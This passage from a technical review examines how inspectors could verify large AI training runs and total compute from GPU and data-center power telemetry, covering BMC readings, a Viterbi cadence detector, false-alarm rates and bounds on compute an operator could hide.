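More detailed tools exist, but they slow the work down. One is NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, a profiler that counts operations and memory traffic inside each program on the GPU. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counts to check the size of a model during inference, which could help a cloud customer find out whether the provider is running a model as large as it promised. The code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, contains tests on three NVIDIA GPUs with claimed sizes 25% above or below the real one.

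Rahman and Tajdari put WAVE's accuracy at 87% to 93% and its overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%. An hour of work would therefore take 13 to 54 hours, which might be acceptable for a short spot check but not for continuous monitoring. The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because WAVE distinguishes between inference models and does not look for training. WAVE's readings are in-band, and no public document shows a BMC collecting anything similar.

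### What remains with a BMC's readings

If the classifier had only a BMC's power and temperature readings, it could still use 26 of the 117 basic statistics, five of the 15 autocorrelations, the periodicity of power and the energy total, but none of the memory features.

Rahman and Tajdari did not report how accuracy changes when counters are missing, so their results don't show how well a BMC version would work. The structure of the classifier they propose for practical use gives some indication. Its first stage decides whether the work is AI at all and relies heavily on peak memory, power and tensor-core activity. (Tensor-core activity is not among the nine counters, so they may mean GPU utilization.) The second stage separates training from inference using only the shape and rhythm of the readings, not the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed.

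A BMC would not provide most of the main inputs to the first stage, but it would still provide the power curve for the second. Without memory readings, training might therefore be harder to distinguish from scientific computing than from inference, though this is an untested guess.

Other studies suggest that power readings alone can reveal a lot about what hardware is running. Karimi and colleagues sorted jobs by their power curves, and *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) used a single power sensor to identify the programs running on an entire rack. But neither study tried to distinguish training from other workloads.

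The missing test would take fairly little work. Researchers could refit the classifier to the power and temperature columns of the existing recordings, then repeat a few hundred of the runs on servers whose BMCs they can read. The second step is necessary because a BMC may average power differently from NVML. In the earlier example, with a mean of 500 watts, the coefficient of variation would be about 0.21 for instantaneous readings and 0.02 for one-second averages, so a classifier fitted to one kind of reading could easily misclassify workloads from the other.

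A BMC might also make up for some of the loss. If it passed on power readings every 150 milliseconds, the rate at which some of NVIDIA's management software collects them, the classifier could use the training cycle itself.

Total server power, which many BMCs report, could serve as a check on the GPU readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared the two on a desktop computer with one GPU, using a smart plug. For idle time and 12 kinds of undisguised work, the best fit was

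power at the plug ≈ 0.97 × GPU power + 76 watts

The GPU's own power reading followed real changes in power well, although the rest of the computer added noise and a typical error of 38 watts remained.

### From half-minute windows to daily alarms

A day contains 2,880 half-minute windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, a GPU that never trains anything would trigger about 88 false flags a day, and 10,000 such GPUs would trigger about 880,000.

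The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common training is. The published rates imply that slightly more than half of the test windows came from training, and 97.4% of the flags were correct. If only 100 of 10,000 windows came from training, the classifier would flag 99 of them and about 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

An inspector therefore has to combine windows before raising an alarm. This would be easy if errors were independent. The chance of five false flags in a row would be 0.0306⁵, or about 3 in 100 million. A single GPU would produce such a series about once in 35 years, and 10,000 GPUs would produce fewer than one a day.

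Errors are correlated, though, because a program that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. In the extreme case, the classifier would always be wrong about a few programs and right about the rest. The data set has 537 runs without training, and misclassifying about 16 of them from start to finish would produce a false-positive rate near 3%. A laboratory that ran one of those programs every day would trigger an alarm every day, however many windows the inspector combined.

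The truth probably lies between these extremes. A common approximation for the number of independent windows that n related ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors in two windows. An hour has 120 half-minute windows. If ρ were 0.2, they would be worth only about five independent ones. Rahman and Tajdari do not report this correlation, and an inspector would need to measure it over days of ordinary work on real servers.

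An inspector looking for a run that lasts for weeks loses little by waiting for more evidence. The inspector could ignore isolated flags and investigate only GPUs that the classifier flags for most of a day, though this could miss short fine-tuning jobs. If the cause was a legitimate program, the inspector could add it to the examples and refit the classifier.

The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, which uses an external current probe, already combines windows in this way. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single GPU. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. In a large data center, an inspector would have to combine evidence from many GPUs as well as many windows.

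## Finding a large training run in the combined power of many machines

The GPUs in a large training run speed up and slow down together, so their power swings add up, while the swings of independent inference servers mostly cancel. An inspector who can read a whole data center's power can therefore look for one regular swing instead of classifying 10,000 GPUs one by one and sorting through the false alarms.

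Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea in their data-center study, simulating both the power draw and a meter outside the operator's control. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their detector flagged at least 96% of five-minute recordings that contained a large training run, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector needs at least two readings a second, which some BMCs may be able to supply.

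### How the swings add up

Suppose that 10,000 GPUs each draw power with a standard deviation of 100 watts. The standard deviation of their total power is 1 megawatt if the GPUs vary in step, as the servers in the Colorado fine-tuning runs did, but only 10 kilowatts if they vary independently.

Inference servers are not always independent, because an operator may divide a large model among several of them. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* notes that these groups may be smaller than training groups, which would make their combined swings smaller too.

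The swing in training also has a fairly steady frequency. A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency, and a steady cycle appears in it as a narrow peak, called a line. If GPUs alternate abruptly between high and low power, the line at the iteration cadence corresponds to a sine wave of amplitude

a = (2/π) × Δp × sin(πd)

where Δp is the difference between high and low power and d is the share of each cycle spent at high power. The rest of the swing appears as weaker lines at multiples of the cadence. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates Δp at 667 watts for an H100, including losses in the power supply. With d at 0.8, the amplitude is about 249 watts per GPU, or 24.9 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs. This is an estimate for GPUs that drop almost to idle in every cycle, so many real runs would have a weaker line.

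Power readings from a single GPU do not represent this signal well. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100 and read its power in-band, the cadence changed the card's 370-watt draw by only a few watts, because the GPU had no others to wait for.

### The simulated data center

Kimpson and colleagues lacked measurements, so they used a model that Min-Seung Ko and Hao Zhu had developed for *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, a study of grid stability. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* warns that no one can confirm simulated signatures of data centers without data from the centers' owners.

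In this model, each training cycle lasts

T = 1 / (f₀ × (1 + ξ))

seconds. The basic cadence f₀ is fixed for each run, at a value between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. The small random number ξ changes with every cycle and has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a one-second cycle typically varies by about a tenth of a second. Power stays high for 55% to 80% of the cycle, then drops by 30% on average. Fine-tuning follows the same pattern with a slower cadence, from 0.3 to 0.7 Hz, and a deeper drop of 80%. One large training run accounts for 90% of the power that AI work draws, and smaller training and fine-tuning jobs for 5% each.

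Ko and Zhu took most of these values from published measurements, but the 90% share is an educated guess. They found that the simulated power curves resembled public recordings, and researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta told them the curves matched their experience. They could not compare the curves numerically with those of a real facility. Their 30% drop is much smaller than the 80% drop that *EasyRider* reports for an H100, so some real runs may be easier to detect than the simulated ones.

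Later modelers have had little more data. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) used one recording of a multi-server job as a reference, a 152-second curve copied from a graph by Choukse and colleagues. The curve had no absolute power scale, so it showed which frequencies were present but not how large the power swings were.

Kimpson and colleagues made the main run's cadence drift slowly. In real clusters, an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow a run by tens of percent for anywhere from seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift its speed by another 1% to 2%.

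They also had to write their own model of inference power, since Ko and Zhu had left inference out. It combines a constant load with random variation between 0.1 and 4 Hz and brief bursts when the system processes new prompts. They deliberately made the random variation large, so that inference varies more in total than training at the relevant frequencies but has no sharp line in its spectrum. They did not check this model against measured inference power. The model represents a single service whose power varies as one unit. With many independent services, the variations would partly cancel, which should make training easier to find than in the simulation.

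The detector had to determine whether the data center's main job was training or inference. In both cases, four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs ran in the background, so detecting that some training was happening was not enough.

### Following a cadence that drifts

A simple detector, which looks for a sharp peak at one frequency, can miss a training run whose cadence drifts during the recording. The drift spreads the peak over many frequencies, which can make the peak disappear into the background. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, where researchers also look for faint tones that slowly change pitch.

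Their method first cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and calculates the power spectrum of each. This produces a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. The method uses only frequencies from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, divided into 23 bins, each 0.0625 Hz wide.

For each bin k in frame j, the method compares the spectral power S with the median of all 23 bins in the same frame:

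L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln median(S in frame j)

A positive L means the bin stands out from its neighbors. Each frame has its own median, so a slow rise in the building's total power does not look like a line.

The method then looks for the best path through the grid, choosing one bin in each frame. The score of a recording is

V = (1/J) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where J is the number of frames and the maximum is over all possible paths. The first sum rewards paths that stay on bright bins. The second subtracts a penalty of λ, set to 1, for every bin that the path moves up or down between frames. A path can therefore follow a line that drifts by about one bin every eight seconds, provided the line is bright enough to make up for the penalties. It cannot profit much from random noise, whose bright spots jump around.

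There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, too many to try. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one by working through the frames in order. At each frame, it keeps only the best path to each bin, because a worse path to the same bin can never overtake it. This takes about 19,000 comparisons for a five-minute recording, which any computer can do almost instantly.

The detector reports training if V is above a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of recordings without the large training run exceeded it. In their example, the threshold was about 0.91, and an inference recording had a V of 0.73.

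### Results for an operator who does not hide

The Viterbi method detected every training recording when the cadence drifted with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 Hz. It detected 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz, which is far more drift than the slowdowns described above would usually cause. A theoretical benchmark that was given the average spectra of both versions of the data center detected every recording, so even the few recordings that the Viterbi method missed contained enough signal to detect.

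The fixed-frequency tests did much worse. A matched filter, which compares the highest peak in the spectrum with the median, detected 98% of recordings when the cadence did not drift. The rate fell to 59% at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. The multitaper F-test, which tests for a perfectly regular wave, never detected more than 3%, because the small random changes in cycle length alone spread a 1 Hz line over about 0.063 Hz, more than twice the width the test can accommodate.

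Each of these rates comes from 200 simulated recordings with the large run and 200 without it. A 1% false-alarm rate means two false alarms in 200 recordings, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 3.6% for the true rate. At exactly 1%, a data center would trigger about three false alarms a day. That is manageable compared with the 880,000 a day that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would produce on 10,000 separate GPUs.

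An inspector can reduce the number further by combining recordings. Kimpson and colleagues compare each score with 5,000 scores from recordings without the large run, and calculate p, roughly the share of those that are at least as high. They convert p into a factor

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply the factors from successive recordings. An alarm sounds when the product exceeds 1,000. An ordinary recording with p = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.71, so the product usually shrinks when nothing is wrong. A recording that beats all 5,000 comparisons multiplies it by 35, and two in a row are enough for an alarm after ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without the large run, this rule raised three false alarms.

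The rule's guarantee holds only if false alarms in different recordings are independent. They may not be if a data center runs the same unusual program for weeks, which could also affect the classifier for single GPUs. Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with recordings from the facility itself, but the inspector must be sure that no large training run is taking place while those recordings are made.

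### The slowest meter that works

These results apply to a meter that takes 20 readings a second. Kimpson and colleagues also tested slower meters and meters that average power over longer periods.

| Readings per second | Averaging window | Recordings detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | None | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |
| 20 | 0.5 s | 94% |
| 20 | 1 s | 32% |

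The meter therefore has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second removes nearly all of a 1 Hz swing, and taking readings more often does not recover it.

Two readings a second are enough only because of aliasing. At that rate, a cadence between 1 and 1.5 Hz appears at a false frequency between 0.5 and 1 Hz, where the detector still finds it. A meter with a sharp anti-aliasing filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the detector's full range.

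The power equipment between the GPUs and the meter can also weaken the signal. In the simulation, a filter that removed half of the swing near the cadence barely affected detection, but one that removed 90% or more at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz cut detection to between 45% and 63%.

A faster meter does not help with runs whose cadence is below 0.3 Hz, because cycles longer than about 3.3 seconds fall outside the detector's range. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* considers cycles of one to ten seconds, and Choukse and colleagues reported even longer ones in some large jobs. An inspector could use longer frames to detect slower cycles, but the method would then have fewer frames in which to follow the drift. The meter could at least take readings less often for these cycles.

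### Other loads with a regular cycle

The detector recognizes a regular power cycle, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model but have such a cycle:

- a program that performs every step of training and then discards the updated weights
- a program that calculates gradients without updating any weights
- a non-AI program with a similar cycle
- a power controller that switches between two levels
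- an inference service whose requests arrive in regular waves

Three classifiers scored these loads by combining several measurements of the power curve, and each labeled at least 97% of every load's recordings as training. More frequent readings would not solve the problem, because no power meter can distinguish two programs with identical power curves.

Some of these loads could occur in a facility that follows the rules. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power management on a real A100 produced a line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. The controllers on different cards should act independently, so this line should become weaker relative to the training signal as the number of GPUs grows. Large batches of offline inference are a bigger concern because they can repeat the same synchronized steps for hours. Scientific simulations that alternate between calculation and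 communication could trigger the detector in the same way.

Gravitational-wave observatories list the specific frequencies at which their own instruments produce noise, and they ignore signals at those frequencies. An inspector could make a similar list for each data center, but an operator who knew the list could adjust a training run so that its power draw varied at one of the ignored frequencies.

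Permitted training is also a problem. If a rule allows fine-tuning or small training runs, their lines may trigger the detector too.

### Replacing the meter with many BMCs

An inspector without a suitable meter could try to add up the power readings from all the BMCs in a data center. No one appears to have tested the Viterbi method on such a sum.

In principle, some BMCs could meet the requirements. NVIDIA's *nsmd* software updates its priority sensors every 150 milliseconds, or nearly seven times a second. The instantaneous power values on B200 and later servers would be suitable if they cover only 25 milliseconds, as those on the H100 do. If the averages that H100 and H200 servers publish cover a full second, as the H100's in-band average does, the detector would miss most runs.

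The amount of data should be manageable. Two readings a second from each of 10,000 GPUs come to 20,000 readings a second, and Shin and colleagues describe a system that collected 460,000 a second from Summit's BMCs. It is unknown whether NVIDIA's Redfish interface can supply two readings a second from each GPU.

Timing is more difficult, because swings can cancel in the sum if the BMCs' clocks disagree.

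Suppose that each server's power follows the same sine wave of frequency f, and that the timing errors have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An error of ε seconds shifts a server's wave by an angle of 2πfε. Only the part of the wave that is still in step, cos(2πfε), contributes to the combined swing. Averaged over all the servers, the share of the swing that survives is

exp(−(2πfσ)² / 2)

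The table applies this formula to a typical fast cadence and to a ten-second cycle.

| Timing error σ | Share left at 0.9 Hz | Share left at 0.1 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 99.8% | 100% |
| 0.1 s | 85% | 99.8% |
| 0.2 s | 53% | 99% |
| 0.5 s | 2% | 95% |
| 1 s | 0% | 82% |

To preserve 90% of the swing at a cadence of 0.9 Hz, timing errors would have to stay below about 0.08 seconds. A delay that affects every server equally does not reduce the swing, because only the differences between servers matter.

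Existing BMC data often falls short of this. NVIDIA's DGX B300 example has timestamps rounded to the nearest second. If the servers took their readings at different points within the second, only 11% of a 0.9 Hz swing would remain. Summit's delays of up to five seconds would leave about 7% if they were spread evenly over that range. The ten-second averages that Shin and colleagues used to handle the delays would erase a one-second cycle.

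Some monitoring systems have more accurate clocks. *DiG* (2018) describes one that adds a small computer to each server and can synchronize measurements to within a millionth of a second. It does not use the BMC because the BMC has little spare processing power and has to keep the server safe. The HDEEM system does use the BMC, and *Design of an energy aware petaflops class high performance cluster* (2023) reports that its timestamps are accurate enough to compare power curves with the work that caused them.

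The closest match in a commercial product may be a node controller that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (2024) describes. It records server and accelerator power ten times a second, independently of the host, with timestamps in microseconds. But programs read these values from files on the host, so an inspector would need to collect them another way before trusting them.

An inspector may also be able to work around inaccurate clocks. If each BMC's clock error stays constant, the inspector can calculate a separate spectrum for each server and add up the spectra instead of the power readings. A spectrum shows how strong a cycle is regardless of when it starts, so the lines add up even when the clocks disagree. The inspector could also estimate each clock's error by comparing when servers in the same job start or pause. Neither approach works if the error changes randomly from one reading to the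 next, because that damages the line in each server's own spectrum.

Unlike a building meter, a set of BMCs would let the inspector add up the power readings of different groups of servers and find out which servers share a cadence, even if several large jobs were running at once. However, the operator controls the BMCs, whereas Kimpson and colleagues assume a meter that the operator cannot alter.

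### What slow readings could still show

One reading every ten seconds is too infrequent to show the cadence of most runs, but an inspector can still check whether many servers change power at the same time. According to *EasyRider*, large training clusters suddenly lose most of their load at the end of iterations and also every few minutes, when a run saves a checkpoint, restarts or has a fault. In ordinary cloud computing, by contrast, the software staggers the start of jobs, and total power changes over minutes or hours.

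If 1,250 servers worked independently and each paused for 30 seconds every hour, about 10 would be paused at any moment, and rarely more than 20. If 1,000 were paused at once, they would almost certainly have a common cause. Timing errors of a second or two would hardly affect this conclusion.

Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, tested a related idea on one-second readings from the electricity grid. They simulated three data centers that worked on a shared training job, and measured how strongly the centers' power moved together over 30 seconds. If each pair of N sites has the same correlation ρ, their index is

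(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N

It ranges from 1/N for independent sites to 1 for sites that move in perfect unison.

At the chosen threshold, the method flagged 52% of the 30-second windows with synchronized changes and 20.8% of the windows without them. It detected only five of 13 separate episodes, mostly missing the short and weak ones. Cooling systems that switched on and off in similar cycles raised the index in normal periods from the 0.33 expected for independent sites to about 0.52.

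Even these figures are hard to apply to an inspection. Chaudhary and colleagues used correlations from the same readings to decide which windows were synchronized, so the test partly compares two calculations on the same data. All three simulated sites were training throughout, so the test did not include inference.

BMC readings could work better than readings at grid connections because GPU power readings leave out the building's cooling equipment and there are far more BMCs than grid connections, though this is reasoning and not a test result. If the correlation between the power of any two of N similar servers is ρ, the variance of their total power is 1 + (N − 1) × ρ times what it would be if the servers were independent. For 1,250 servers, a correlation of only 0.02 would make the variance 26 times as large.

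BMC data from Summit provide evidence that slow readings can reveal coordinated power changes, although Summit's jobs were mainly scientific. Shin and colleagues searched ten-second data from 840,000 jobs for power changes averaging more than 868 watts per server and found none in about 97% of the jobs. Some jobs caused large swings many times, and among the largest swings, an interval of about 200 seconds was especially common. OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that operates Summit, reports that the machine's power draw, which peaks at 13 megawatts, can swing by up to 7 megawatts in less than a minute.

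Simultaneous pauses still do not identify a job as AI training, and a storage failure or a power limit could also affect thousands of servers at once. Repetition would help rule out these other causes. A run that saved a checkpoint every half hour for 60 days would pause 2,880 times, each time on nearly the same servers. The number of servers that pause together would also give the inspector an estimate of the job's size, which the presence of a line in the total power does not.

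## Estimating total compute from energy and utilization

An inspector who knows that 16,384 GPUs worked on one training run for six months can estimate how many operations the run used. The estimate will probably be right to within a factor of two or three if the operator is honest. If the operator is hiding work, power readings constrain the total only loosely, because GPUs can perform very different numbers of operations using the same energy.

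### Two formulas

The first method is the product already used to size a training run: the number of GPUs (N), the peak rate of each (H), the model FLOP utilization (U) and the length of the run in seconds (L). If C is the total number of operations, then

C = N × H × U × L

The second method starts from energy:

C = E / e

E is the total energy the GPUs used, and e is the average energy per operation. This average includes the energy a chip uses whether or not it is calculating.

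A BMC can help determine N, L and, on B200 and later servers, E. But H depends on the number format the program uses, and U depends on how well the software runs, and no public document shows a BMC reporting either.

The energy method does not avoid this problem. If P is the average power of one GPU, then

e = P / (H × U)

so an inspector who works out e this way has to know U already. The energy method is an independent check only if e comes from somewhere else, such as a test of a similar model on the same type of GPU.

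### A run of 10^26 FLOP

Pedersen and colleagues calculate the H100's peak rate by multiplying its 132 processor blocks by 4,096 operations per block per clock cycle and a tensor-core clock of 1.83 GHz, which gives 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP reaches 40% of that rate and each GPU draws 600 watts on average.

- Each GPU performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 3.96 × 10^14, operations per second.
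- The run needs 10^26 / (3.96 × 10^14), or about 2.53 × 10^11, GPU-seconds. That is 70 million GPU-hours.
- On 16,384 GPUs it takes 179 days.
- The GPUs use 70 million hours × 0.6 kilowatts, or about 42 gigawatt-hours.
- Each operation costs about 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster of this size. The 42 gigawatt-hours cover only the GPUs. A meter for the whole building would show more because it would include the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling.

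A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need a tenth of the GPU time and energy: 7 million GPU-hours, or 18 days on the same cluster, and 4.2 gigawatt-hours.

### The error in an honest estimate

Suppose an inspector has established the 70 million GPU-hours and the 600 watts but has to guess the rest. The table shows how the result depends on the guess.

| Model FLOP utilization and number format | Total compute | Energy per operation |
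|---|---|---|
| 20%, 16-bit | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.0 pJ |
| 25%, 16-bit | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 pJ |
| 40%, 16-bit | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 pJ |
| 60%, 16-bit | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 pJ |
| 40%, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.8 pJ |
| 60%, 8-bit | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.5 pJ |

The highest total is six times the lowest. The 5% error of the power sensor hardly matters beside this.

The range for utilization, the share of peak arithmetic a job achieves, comes from Erben and colleagues, who put language-model training between 20% and 60%. Real jobs can fall below that. Pedersen and colleagues consider 35% to 50% healthy, but 608 training jobs on H100s at NVIDIA averaged 25%, and ten jobs on 1,536 GPUs averaged 12%. One robotics run on 256 GPUs was slow because a debugging option had been left on, and removing it raised utilization by a factor of 2.5.

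An H100's peak rate is twice as high in 8-bit format as in 16-bit, so the estimate depends on the number format. But a smaller format doesn't always mean more operations per second. During a run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs, the developers sometimes switched from a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic to 16-bit only, and each GPU's operations per second stayed roughly the same. When the formats on a shared GPU are unclear, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the smallest format, which may overstate the total but is unlikely to miss a large run.

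The inspector could ask the developer for the utilization figure, but even an honest developer can get it wrong. In one job on 288 GPUs, the training software reported 54%, while an estimate from tensor-core activity gave 26%. Pedersen and colleagues traced the difference to the software's count of operations, which was about three times too high because it did not account for the model compressing its data before passing it to specialized sub-networks. The corrected utilization was 18%. The tensor-core figure is a useful check, but it comes from in-band counters.

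A better check is to count the operations from the design of the model. The forward and backward passes together take about six operations per weight for each token, so

C ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the formula counts only those active weights. Erben and colleagues apply it to Llama 3.1 405B and get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, against 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. They also cite a comparison in which the hardware and design methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs were guesses. If a developer's two estimates differ by more than that, the inspector has a reason to ask for more detail.

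The design method requires knowing the size of the model and its training data, which companies often keep secret. The hardware method needs less sensitive information, but it cannot show what technique the operations were for or which of several programs on a GPU performed them. It may also count operations that a reporting rule excludes. For example, some training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. The EU does not require providers to count these repeated calculations, but the GPUs still use energy on them.

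Under EU guidance, providers may choose either method, and their estimate should be accurate to within 30%. An inspector who knew only GPU-hours and energy could not reach that accuracy.

### Why GPU utilization cannot replace model FLOP utilization

The GPU utilization counter records only whether a program is running, so using it as U in the first formula can overestimate compute. In the example above, a reading of 100% would raise the estimate from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

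Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured how far GPU power and utilization can diverge. They trained small language models in almost 3,000 runs on five NVIDIA GPUs and one AMD GPU, using a single GPU at a time. They varied the model, number format, text length and batch size, and read both power and utilization in-band.

When the batch size grew from 1 to 128, model FLOP utilization rose by a factor of 36 to 72, depending on the GPU. GPU utilization only about doubled on the NVIDIA cards, from 40–55% to about 90%. On the AMD card, it was 100% at every batch size, while model FLOP utilization rose from 1.2% to 44%. An observer relying on AMD's counter would have estimated the same amount of computation for jobs that differed by a factor of 37.

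A BMC that reported GPU utilization would therefore not supply the missing value in the first formula. The counter could still help establish L, the time the GPUs were in use.

### Estimating utilization from power

Because the BMC reports power, an inspector might try to estimate model FLOP utilization from it. Enskat and Wiesner found that a straight line fit the relationship reasonably well on most of the GPUs, as long as speed was limited by arithmetic rather than memory access. On the A100, power rose by about 4.5 watts for each percentage point of utilization. The line predicted power with an average error of 11%.

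The paper set out to predict power from utilization. Estimating utilization from power is harder, because a GPU draws much of its power at almost any level of utilization. The A100 drew 189 watts at 0.4% utilization with one example per batch, and 307 watts at 28% with 128 examples. An 11% error at 307 watts is 34 watts, which corresponds to 7.5 percentage points of utilization. The inspector could not tell 28% from 21% or 36%, so the estimate of total compute could easily be off by a quarter. The sensor's 5% error alone would change the estimate by about 12%.

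Fitting a separate line for each combination of number format and batch size reduced the average error in predicted power to about 1%. But a BMC has access to neither the format nor the batch size, and the error was measured on the same data used to fit the lines. Each run also used a single GPU, so the data don't include the waits for other GPUs that lower average power in a large job.

The same measurements show that assuming a fixed energy per operation is risky. On the A100, an operation used roughly 40 times as much energy with one example per batch as with 128. An operator might run a small declared job this inefficiently to make it appear to explain a large electricity bill, though no developer would choose to run a large training job this way.

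### When the operator hides work

Most of the errors described so far are accidental and come from software or reporting. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues ask how much extra work an operator could hide on purpose. In their scenario, the operator declares a number of operations. The verifier has a power meter that the operator cannot falsify, and some other way to confirm that the declared work took place. The verifier then has to find out whether the hardware did anything more.

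Their model of a GPU's power is

P = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that each operation adds, and P₀ is the overhead, the power that goes to everything else. (Unlike the average e, r leaves out the power the chip draws anyway.)

Estimating compute this way is difficult because the operator can change r by changing the number format, the input values, the voltage or the distance that data travels from memory. Suppose a GPU draws 300 watts, of which 100 are overhead. The other 200 watts could power 100 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules each, or 200 trillion at 1 picojoule, and the power curve would be the same in both cases.

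Neither faster readings nor longer observation solves this. If r and P₀ can change freely from moment to moment, the shape of the power curve contains no more information about the number of operations than the total energy does. Longer observation averages out random noise in the meter, but an operator can use operations that take little energy throughout the run.

### The energy cap and the capacity cap

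Two things limit how much the operator can hide.

The first is energy. An honest operator might have done the declared work in the most expensive way, with the highest overhead, so the verifier cannot object to any total up to that amount. A dishonest operator does the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeps the overhead low and spends the difference on covert operations. The most it can hide is

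covert operations = [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + overhead range] / r_covert

where r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, the overhead range is an amount of energy, and r_covert is the lowest energy per covert operation.

To compare machines, Kimpson and colleagues divide everything by the machine's capacity, the number of operations it could do in the same period at its peak rate in the declared format. They write h for the declared work as a share of capacity and β for the largest covert amount that the reading leaves possible. The energy cap becomes

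β ≤ s × h + b

with s = (r_high − r_low) / r_covert. The term b is the overhead range in watts divided by r_covert and by the peak rate.

The second limit is time. Even at peak speed, the declared work occupies at least a share h of the period, so covert work has at most 1 − h. If the covert work uses a format with γ times the peak rate of the declared format, the capacity cap is

β ≤ (1 − h) × γ

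Both caps apply, so the smaller one decides:

β(h) = min[s × h + b, (1 − h) × γ]

More declared work provides more energy to hide behind but leaves less time. The worst case for the verifier lies where the two caps are equal:

h = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

### Measurements on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured the inputs on an NVIDIA A100, reading energy from NVML's in-band counter, which they treated as a trusted laboratory instrument. BMCs on B200 and later servers report the same kind of counter, so a verifier could apply the method to out-of-band readings. The values measured on the A100 would not apply to those newer GPUs, and the guarantee would hold only if the readings were genuine.

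The first experiment measured the energy per operation of one matrix multiplication in 60 versions, which combined five number formats, two ways of storing the data and six kinds of input. Inputs of all zeros used the least energy, and a checkerboard in which every bit changed from one number to the next used the most. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules across all formats, and from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules among the 16-bit versions. The format alone changed the energy by a factor of up to 13.5, the input values by a factor of up to 1.9 and the storage by up to 4%.

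The second experiment measured the overhead. With no declared work running, the GPU drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after heavy use. Allowing for a 5% meter error in either direction widens this range to 41.2 watts.

The third experiment measured how much energy covert work adds. The team filled 30% of a ten-second period with a fixed 16-bit job, then added varying numbers of covert multiplications in the remaining time. Total energy rose linearly with the number of covert operations. Each additional 8-bit operation added 0.53 picojoules and each 16-bit operation 0.77, with lower confidence limits of 0.51 and 0.76. The covert operations added so little energy partly because the GPU's overhead was already drawing power without them, and partly because they multiplied zeros.

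The A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format and 624 trillion in 8-bit. For 16-bit declared work and 8-bit covert work, the inputs are

- s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14
- b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 × 10^12 per second) = 0.26
- γ = 624 / 312 = 2

The energy and capacity caps are equal at h = (2 − 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 0.42, where the energy cap is 2.14 × 0.42 + 0.26 = 1.16 and the capacity cap is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16.

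The value can exceed one because it is measured relative to the machine's capacity in the declared format, here 16-bit. The declared work needs at least 42% of the time. In the other 58%, the GPU can run 8-bit operations at twice the 16-bit rate, completing 1.16 times as many operations as it could in the whole period at 16-bit. If the covert work must also use 16-bit format, the worst case falls to 0.66, at h = 0.34.

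### Between 0.41 and 1.16

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound because it assumes that several conditions that favor the operator all hold on one GPU in the same period. The declared and covert work must both use as little energy per operation as possible, and the overhead must be as low as possible. There may be no program that achieves this. The bound also assumes that the GPU runs at its published peak rates. It would be 0.91 at the rates that the team's own programs reached.

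To measure how much computation an operator could hide, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. In the honest run, the GPU performed a declared number of 16-bit multiplications on inputs that took more energy to multiply, then sat idle. In the dishonest run, it performed the same number on inputs that took less energy and used the saved energy for covert 8-bit work. The dishonest run passed if its energy use was no more than three standard deviations above the honest average.

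| Declared work, as a share of capacity | Covert work that passed |
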